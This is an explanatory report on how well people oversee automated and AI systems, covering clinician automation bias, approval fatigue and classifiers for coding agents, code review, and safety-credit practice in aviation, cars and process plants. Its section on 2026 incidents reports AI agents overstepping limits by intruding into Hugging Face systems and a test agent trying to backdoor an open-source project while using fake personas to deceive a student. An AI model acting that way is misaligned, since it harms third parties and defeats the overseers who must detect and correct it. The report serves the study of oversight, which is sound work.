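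The researchers had predicted the opposite. The participants may have lost confidence in themselves sooner than they lost trust in the system. They had heard that it was 96% accurate, so when it disagreed with them, they may have concluded that they were wrong. Schlicker and colleagues regard this explanation as tentative. Judging first might still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, although it takes more time.

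Explanations of AI predictions also have a mixed record. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians patient descriptions with AI predictions. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and accuracy still fell by about nine points when the predictions came with explanations. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points. Explanations may therefore help when the model is sound, but they gave the clinicians little protection against the biased model.

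Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that helps explain such results. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided, and when people have a reason to check. A doctor can quickly compare a drug recommendation with the guideline it cites. But with a heat map that highlights part of a lung, she may still have to judge for herself whether that part is diseased.

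Developers can also show how confident the system is, which in theory can be very useful. The 2025 paper *Beyond Accuracy* uses a signal detection model to compare AI advisers. It finds that a less accurate system can lead to better human decisions if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly, because the person then knows when to take over.

The knee study shows that people don't always take over when they should. The researchers showed a colour-coded reliability figure with every AI diagnosis and warned clinicians beforehand not to depend on diagnoses with low confidence. But wrong advice misled clinicians most often when the system's stated confidence was 25%, and in part of the low-confidence range they did worse with the AI diagnosis than without it.

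The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the system had withheld its 16 riskiest diagnoses and left the clinicians to read those scans alone. AI would have misled clinicians 42% less often and corrected them only 3% less often. But total mistakes would have dropped by just 9%, from 290 to 265, because clinicians also make mistakes without AI. This was a simulation based on the clinicians' earlier answers, and nobody has shown that they would behave the same way once they noticed that the system gave no diagnosis for difficult scans.

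Simplifying the AI signal is a milder version of the same idea. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, researchers replaced a detailed AI signal with a few broad categories, whose boundaries they had calculated in advance. The specialists made better decisions with these categories than with the loan application alone. This approach keeps the person involved in every case, but choosing the boundaries requires some knowledge of how people respond to the signal.

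Training has helped less than its popularity suggests. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module based on the experiment with Greek teachers, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. In the Beijing study, clinicians were told about the system's weaknesses, yet wrong advice still misled them 132 times. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the clinicians denied that AI had misled them. People who don't believe they are affected have little reason to apply their training.

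Familiarity with technology may not help either. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who were confident with technology, younger than 51 or more highly educated, but had no clear effect on the others. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences are uncertain. Attitudes may matter more than knowledge. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that AI had extracted from company reports. According to the training module, their attitudes towards AI predicted missed errors better than any demographic trait, and sceptics caught more errors. An employer could consider this when choosing overseers, but would have to check that the sceptics did not also reject too many correct outputs.

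Researchers have also proposed remedies that still need testing. According to the radiological society RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines ways to help people judge answers from an AI system they know is usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is not simple.

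Schlicker and colleagues would shift part of the job of checking for errors from the individual doctor to the hospital or developer, which can monitor thousands of outputs for changes that no single case reveals. If software that usually flags murmurs in one patient in ten starts flagging them in one in fifty, an automatic check on that rate could detect the drop within days, while a doctor who sees a handful of those patients might never notice. This monitoring works for a sudden malfunction that affects many outputs, but it would not detect an isolated mistake about one patient.

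## How well do people supervise AI systems that act on their own?

A programmer supervising a coding agent has to judge a stream of actions while trying to get her own task done, whereas a radiologist reviewing an AI finding judges one output at a time. Most of the agent's actions are harmless, but some can't be undone. Until August 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to approve each command by default before it ran.

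### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users are much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposes.

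A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, any more than it did for the loan officer who nearly always followed the credit score. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves 97% of commands still rejects 30 for every dangerous one. The rejected plans are also hard to interpret, since a user may want a different design.

Anthropic measured attention more directly by planting an error in a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's classifier, software that decides whether to allow or block each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown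 after they had answered 50 or more requests.

These testers probably had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because they had no projects of their own to lose in the test environment. Some of the decline may have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. The result also suited Anthropic's plans, since the company was about to replace manual approval with the classifier. Anthropic didn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so nobody can calculate their d′. But the commands were clearly dangerous, which suggests that most testers missed them through inattention rather than a lack of skill.

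Response credit depends more on whether testers catch the commands the classifier misses than on either one's detection rate. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers caught 6 of those. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16. A tester and the classifier together would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. On these figures, a safety case could give the person almost no credit as a second check.

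The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what Anthropic employees wanted. In most of the misses, it correctly identified the action as risky but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up" some code had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has an advantage over the classifier in such cases because users know what they meant. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

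Many users had stopped reviewing individual commands long before the default changed. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule broad enough to let almost any command run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. An assessor who assumed that every user approved every command would therefore overestimate how much human review took place.

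Users also rely on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the share passed 40% among the most experienced users, but the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

So experienced users seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop, where they approve less and step in more. This may be a sensible use of their attention. But users may interrupt because they changed their minds rather than because they caught an error, and experienced users may also set harder tasks. In text that The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic adds that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit themselves.

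On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Users now see a request mainly when the classifier has blocked something and the agent can't find a safer route. Dangerous commands should make up a larger share of these requests, and people tend to catch more errors when errors are common. Anthropic's article gives no figure for how well users judge these requests.

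### Reviewing code after an agent has written it

People also review an agent's finished work. A developer submits a set of code changes as a pull request, and the team merges it into the shared code if it passes review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The engineers reached this goal in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of pull requests.

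Pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only 50%, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company covered the shortfall mostly with software.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
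| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Almost all of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which roughly doubled per reviewer. Reviewers were probably reading less closely, since they had twice as much to read but didn't comment more often, though a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment.

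The company's usual measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that the team merged stayed flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The flat merge rate doesn't show that review worked as well as before, because a team that reviews less strictly has less reason to reject changes.

The revert rate is more informative, since it reflects problems that somebody found after merging. It depends roughly on

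p × (1 − d) × r

where p and d are again the error prevalence and the detection rate, and r is the chance that somebody later notices a merged fault and reverses the change. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 5% are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of the faults. Twenty faulty changes get through. If AI halves the share of faulty changes to 2.5% and reviewers catch only 20% of them, 20 faulty changes still get through. The revert rate stays the same even though the detection rate has fallen by two-thirds.

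If AI code had been as faulty as the old code and review had collapsed, reverts should have risen, unless people had also become worse at noticing faults after merging. The revert rate stayed flat, and He and colleagues reasonably conclude that quality did not suddenly drop. They caution that their measures miss defects and incidents, and that the company may have applied its "created by AI" label to safer changes. The data can't show what reviewers contributed, so they wouldn't justify response credit for the reviewers who remain.

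Studies of other organisations disagree about whether AI code gets less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people in 224 organisations typically reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, by a median of about 8 percentage points. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. But in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although teams merged them faster. He et al. also found that people left about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests, after allowing for their size.

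Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. A longer pull request can get more comments in total but fewer per line. Among the 224 organisations, comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for those that didn't. Reviewers seem to be paying less attention to both kinds, which fits a shortage of time better than a special trust in AI.

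### How long people took to notice

Aircraft manufacturers check their assumptions about crews against service experience, the record of what happens in actual use. Several incidents in 2026 provide a little of this evidence for AI agents.

The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first action that investigators recovered to 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits much of the detection to the company's own AI. A language model sorted through security signals, and SecurityBrief UK reports that the pattern among those signals exposed the intrusion.

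The date of detection is less certain. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. By either account, Hugging Face noticed within about two days of the agents entering its production systems.

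OpenAI took much longer to notice what its own agents had done. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists the dates OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own package server, which the agents had used to reach the internet. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. That was 11 days after the first recovered action.

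Outside investigators have not checked OpenAI's account of how it found out. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an independent review, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident while testing how well agents could solve a hacking exercise. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt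 lasted 34 hours.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation while it ran, so detection might have taken even longer if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

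| Incident | Who noticed | Activity began | When they noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, with AI-assisted monitoring | 11 July, on entry to its production systems | By 13 July | Up to about 2 days |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | 9 July, first recovered action | 19 July, and the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 10 to 11 days |
| AISI test | A student outside AISI | 25 July | Before AISI stopped the agent on 28 July | Up to 3 days |
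| AISI test | AISI, with general security monitoring | 25 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days |

AISI's report says a human maintainer caught the malicious code, but SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) says the first warning came from someone with no role in the project. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to strengthen his portfolio after being turned down for more than 20 internships, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. He told the maintainer that the code was malicious. Two accounts, both run by the agent, insisted he was wrong, and he began to doubt himself. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer closed the request.

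Demir did everything an overseer should do, including rechecking the evidence when others contradicted him. But nobody had assigned him to watch the project, so no safety case could have counted on him being there. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

Incidents like these show how long failures went unnoticed, but not what share of failures people catch, because we don't know how many somebody could have noticed. AISI found that agents had overstepped in 10 of 122 runs, but that is how often agents misbehaved in one test, not how often the people watching such agents catch them. The table also omits failures that nobody has discovered, which may have lasted the longest. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

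The date of a public disclosure is an even rougher guide to how quickly people notice a problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The gap of more than three months is only an upper limit on how long it took somebody to notice the breaches.

### The supervisor in the Uber test car

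In the 2026 incidents, people were slow to notice partly because nobody was watching the agents continuously. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A paid operator sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch continuously and take over if the system failed.

In its 2019 report on the crash, the NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

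In practice, Uber had given its operator response credit. It had limited its system's emergency braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to step in. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Some months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Each change made safety depend more on one person's attention during long drives when she rarely had to do anything.

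The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for assessing its risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a usually reliable system less closely. The car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings. If managers had reviewed them more often, they could have discovered before the crash that an operator was looking away from the road.

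This was one crash, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for test drivers. It does show that paying someone to watch and giving her full control of the car do not guarantee that she is watching when the system fails.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way developers build agents makes lapses of attention more likely and, over time, erodes the skills that overseers need. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them. The user who has to check the agent also benefits from its work and wants the task finished. She begins to approve requests out of habit and loses track of what the agent is doing. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice at the task and becomes less able to recognise a mistake.

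In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a version of this problem an irony of automation. Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled and leaves them the rare, difficult cases that most require those skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop specific to AI. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve any plan that sounds fluent and confident, training can favour agents that produce such plans, which are even harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues largely infer this loop from related findings, such as users' preference for chatbots that flatter them.

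Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of the effects on people, in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Developers also describe approving an agent's actions as stultifying. One study measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is quite different from supervising an agent, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the finding only as initial evidence.

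Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent's user is expected to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt fast enough while agents keep changing. Others may object that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but say that people rarely study every detail and that better displays cannot make reviewers less tired or give them expertise they lack.

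A third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers make agents better aligned with users' intentions. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that current laws and safety frameworks still call for oversight. These are good reasons to care about oversight now, but they don't settle how much oversight a far more reliable agent would need.

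The data from coding agents are better evidence that overseers lose attention than that they lose skill. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but a single session is too short for expertise to fade. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a doubled workload could explain the thinner reviews even if every reviewer was as skilled as before. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often, which is some evidence against the idea that people simply become passive. Long-term loss of skill in people who supervise agents remains plausible, but none of these studies measured the same overseers' ability to find errors over months or years.

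Employers would need different remedies for fatigue and fading skills. For fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgment. For fading skills, they recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also propose seeded errors, but warn that employers could misuse the results to judge staff performance. If a programmer misses a seeded error at five o'clock but catches a similar one the next morning, she probably needed a break. If she misses both, she may need more practice writing code herself.

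## How far does the comparison with pilots hold?

Pilots also get tired and lose skills they seldom use, but aviation has ways of managing both. Regulators limit pilots' working hours. Airline pilots hold a licence, qualify for the type of aircraft they fly, and return regularly to a simulator to practise failures they may never meet in service. Few AI overseers have similar limits, qualifications or recurrent training. A radiologist has trained for years to read scans, but not necessarily to catch a particular program's mistakes, and a programmer needs no qualification to approve an agent's commands.

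Even in aviation, training doesn't fully make up for a lack of practice. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the crew failed to carry out the standard stall recovery. Two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring systems than flying by hand.

### What the overseer can see

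A serious aircraft failure usually sets off an alert, and the 737 MAX crews had too many. AI overseers often get no alert, because a wrong diagnosis looks the same on screen as a right one. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against assuming that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case. A system may register high uncertainty and still continue if its designers gave it no way to hand the case over. AI overseers are therefore less able than pilots to notice a failure, unless separate monitoring software alerts them.

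This difference affects the kind of mistake people make. The EDPS attributes the 737 MAX crashes partly to overreliance on automation, but that explanation fits the flight data poorly. The Lion Air crew that crashed had repeatedly trimmed against MCAS, resisting the automation without working out how to stop it. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis, by contrast, may never have doubted it.

People who oversee AI also know less than pilots about how their systems fail. Aircraft engineers list the ways each function could go wrong, and crews have checklists for many of those failures. Gaube and colleagues explain that this is harder with AI because the systems are opaque, their accuracy can drift, and agents that act more independently can fail in new ways. Developers also release new systems quickly, so a programmer may have to learn a new model's weaknesses within months, while a pilot can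 use what she learns about an aircraft's weaknesses for years.

In both fields, a system can distort the evidence that people use to judge it. On flight 447, the wings' angle of attack became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

AI can influence an overseer's judgment less noticeably. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A radiologist can guard against this by examining the original scan, which puts her in a better position than the crew of flight 447. An official who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with, and so is in a worse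 position than a pilot with a second set of instruments.

### Time, volume and authority

An official who reviews an AI recommendation on a benefit claim may have days to decide, far longer than a pilot has to deal with a failure in flight. Flight 447 hit the ocean four minutes and 20 seconds after its airspeed probes froze. The official can ask the applicant for documents, consult a colleague and return to the file the next morning. Organisations can also look for errors over longer periods. Gaube and colleagues give the example of checking many decisions together for unfair treatment of a group, which a reviewer could miss in any single case. People overseeing a system don't have this extra time when it acts in seconds, as the Uber test car did.

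A heavy caseload can use up the extra time. If the official has 30 days to decide each claim but must handle 600 claims in a 160-hour working month, she has an average of 16 minutes per claim. She is less able to give each decision her full attention than a pilot, who rarely faces a serious failure. However, her employer can measure her performance more easily, because the number of claims she decides in a month is greater than the number of emergencies most pilots face in a career.

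Pilots generally have clearer authority than people who oversee AI systems. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS. Overseers who can overrule a system may hesitate because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right. Some agencies also make staff justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent some mistaken overrides, but it makes real errors harder to correct.

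### Green's argument against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that these policies have two flaws.

The first is that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. US judges often override algorithmic advice, but Green considers many of these overrides harmful. Judges frequently detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can even increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Green also points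 out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions.

The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the software's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to use it in sentencing if they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because judges have no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

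Green would put the burden of proof on the agency by assuming that human oversight doesn't work unless the agency proves that it does. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee it. Researchers would usually run experiments with laypeople first and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case, and the agency would keep monitoring its overseers afterwards. When Green wrote, he found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use.

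His claim about what people can do is too sweeping. He himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The clinicians who read knee scans also corrected two-thirds of the wrong AI diagnoses. Judges' overrides are hard to assess, because a judge may have a good reason that the risk score leaves out. But the variation between settings strengthens the case for shifting the burden of proof. If overseers catch a fifth of errors in one setting and two-thirds in another, an agency can't know how well its own staff will do until it tests them.

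Green thinks some algorithms violate people's rights even when they are accurate, so governments should not use them at all. Catching more errors would not solve this problem, and better oversight could make it worse by making the algorithms harder to challenge.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

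One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing through the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose repair set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error.

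Elish argues that certification can have the same effect. Under the standard she cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, the pilot appears to be the only part of the system that malfunctioned. Response credit carries a similar risk. Once an assessor assumes that a person will respond correctly, a wrong response looks like that person's failure, even if nobody checked whether the person could realistically have responded correctly.

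The operator of the Uber test car is a harder case, because she was looking at her phone instead of being ready to take over. She and Uber can both be responsible for the death, since the company had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking. Yet the local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, so some technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they don't show how often it occurs.

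### Replies to the critics

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give several others, including protecting the dignity of the person affected, making someone accountable, and slowing down a process that moves too fast. An asylum applicant may reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that person is no more accurate than a machine. She may also want someone to go to if she disputes the result.

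These are good reasons to require oversight, and none depends on a detection rate. But they don't justify response credit, because a dignified hearing can still end in the wrong decision. Oversight also needs more than a person's presence to serve these purposes. The applicant gains little dignity from an official who clicks "approve" without reading her file, or from an appeal to someone who can't change the decision. An official who is accountable but has no control becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for errors she couldn't prevent.

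Defenders of AI laws can also point out that these laws assign no numerical credit to an overseer. This is a good defence of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which eases no other requirement in return for oversight, but not of rules that lighten other duties when a person takes part, such as the exceptions from high-risk status and the restrictions on solely automated decisions. A safety argument can give a person credit without using a number. Boeing assigned no number to pilots' reliability, but it counted on their response when it rated the severity of an MCAS failure.

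The EDPS suggests a way to limit this kind of credit. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it would presume that the system is making the decisions by itself. Its example is police in Durham, England, who had the final say on whether to send suspects to a rehabilitation programme but frequently followed a risk-scoring tool. If lawmakers applied this presumption to the legal exceptions, an organisation would have to show that its reviewers made a real difference before it could benefit. That would go beyond the existing ban on sham involvement. The Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* repeats official guidance that organisations can't avoid the GDPR's restrictions by "fabricating human involvement", but that wording doesn't cover a sincere reviewer who misses most errors.

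Another defence is that oversight is only one of several safeguards. Gaube and colleagues describe it as part of a larger system of risk management, since it cannot address every risk. This defence is strong if the other safeguards would be adequate without the overseer. They weren't on the 737 MAX, where the severity rating that depended on pilots also permitted a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS. Green's second flaw is also relevant, because officials who trust human oversight may demand less from the other safeguards.

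Imperfect review can often reduce harm, which is a good reason to keep a reviewer who corrects more harm than she causes, but it doesn't show how much credit a safety argument should give her. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month, and a reviewer catches 40 of them without introducing any, leaving 60. If the developer then counts on her to catch most errors and releases a cheaper version that makes 200, she catches 80 and misses 120. People are worse off than they were with the original system and no reviewer.

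### Three separate charges

Critics of human oversight often treat three charges as one: that nobody tested whether people would catch errors, that the test conditions were unrepresentative, or that a test showed people would not catch them. An untested assumption that people will catch errors might still be true, so it should be tested. If the test was unrealistic, someone should repeat it under working conditions. If a sound test has shown that the assumption is false, the assessor should withdraw the credit for human oversight or change the system.

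| Assumption | Charge that fits best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots will recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement | Unrepresentative test | Boeing's simulator test left out the alerts that a faulty sensor would cause |
| Pilots will respond correctly within four seconds | Found false as a general rule | Studies measured longer times, including among airline pilots |
| Reviewers will catch errors in systems that benefit from legal exceptions | Not tested, unless an organisation does so voluntarily | The laws set no performance test |
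| Clinicians will catch wrong AI recommendations | Unrepresentative tests | Errors were more common than in a highly accurate product, and results varied widely |
| Officials will correct faulty risk scores | Found false in some settings | Judges' overrides often increased detention, but staff in Allegheny County caught many errors |
| Users who approve each command will stop dangerous ones | Found false in the main test | Testers rejected 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands |
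| Engineers will catch faults in AI-written code | Not tested directly | Merge and revert rates don't reveal the detection rate |
| Responders will judge alarms about AI agents correctly | Barely tested | OpenAI reported one quick response but no error rate |

Criticism of a safety argument can grow stronger or weaker as evidence accumulates. Before the crashes, a critic could say only that Boeing had tested its assumption about MCAS under the wrong conditions. The crashes then showed that relying on that assumption was unsafe. In the case of dangerous commands, new evidence could weaken the criticism, because Anthropic's testers had no projects of their own to lose. If programmers working on their own code caught most of the dangerous commands, that would show the earlier test was unrepresentative.

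## How do other safety fields decide how much to rely on an operator?

Car makers, chemical companies, nuclear plants and medical device makers also count on people to respond when something goes wrong. Regulators and industry bodies in these fields have worked out how much credit an assessor may give those responses, under what conditions and with what evidence. Some use a probability that engineers enter in a calculation, while others use a test that produces no failure rate.

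### Drivers

ISO 26262, an international standard, covers dangerous faults in a car's electronics. Engineers rate how badly a fault could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could prevent the injury. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* lists four classes for this last rating, known as controllability:

- C0: controllable in general
- C1: simply controllable
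- C2: normally controllable, meaning that most drivers could act to prevent injury
- C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable

Together, the three ratings determine how rigorously engineers must develop the part. Controllability is therefore a form of response credit. If two faults could cause the same injuries in equally common situations, the one that drivers can handle more easily may have less demanding requirements. The scale also allows partial credit, which an FAA specialist had proposed for pilots by 2002.

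RESPONSE 3's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009) proposes ways to evaluate the controllability of driver assistance systems. In a common test, 20 drivers encounter a fault and all 20 must cope with it. If they do, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 86% of similar drivers would cope too. This supports the claim that most drivers can control the fault, but as many as one in seven might still fail.

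Drivers who know they are in a test may also do better than they would in everyday driving, because a driver who expects a fault may already have her hands ready. Testers can hide the purpose of the drive, but they can fully surprise each driver only once, which makes large tests expensive.

Controllability tests usually start with a person who is already driving, but in a car that drives itself, that person may be watching a film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers passenger cars that can keep themselves in a lane without the driver's constant attention. When the driver has to take over, the system issues a "transition demand", and she has a set time to respond. If she doesn't, the car must bring itself safely to a stop. The regulation also requires the car to switch off any built-in display she was using for something else, so that it doesn't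 distract her from the warning.

The driver can still prevent an unnecessary stop, but safety doesn't depend entirely on her answering the demand. However, a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and the car issues a demand only if the system detects that it needs help. In Tempe, Uber's system never correctly predicted Elaine Herzberg's path.

The handover is harder at higher speeds. The original regulation, in force from January 2021, covered speeds up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*). Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and emergency stops (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). A driver who takes ten seconds to respond travels about 170 metres at the old limit and 360 metres at the new one.

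### Operators in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Engineers estimate how often a dangerous fault will occur, then multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. One safeguard can be an operator who responds to an alarm.

*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces an example from a 2000 draft of IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard. In the example, a chemical reactor loses its cooling water, pressure rises, and a connected column could burst and start a fire.

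| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cooling water fails | 0.1 times a year |
| Something ignites the vapour, despite controls on electrical equipment | 0.1 |
| Control system fails to shut off the steam that heats the reactor | 0.1 |
| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | 0.1 |
| Someone is in the restricted area | 0.1 |
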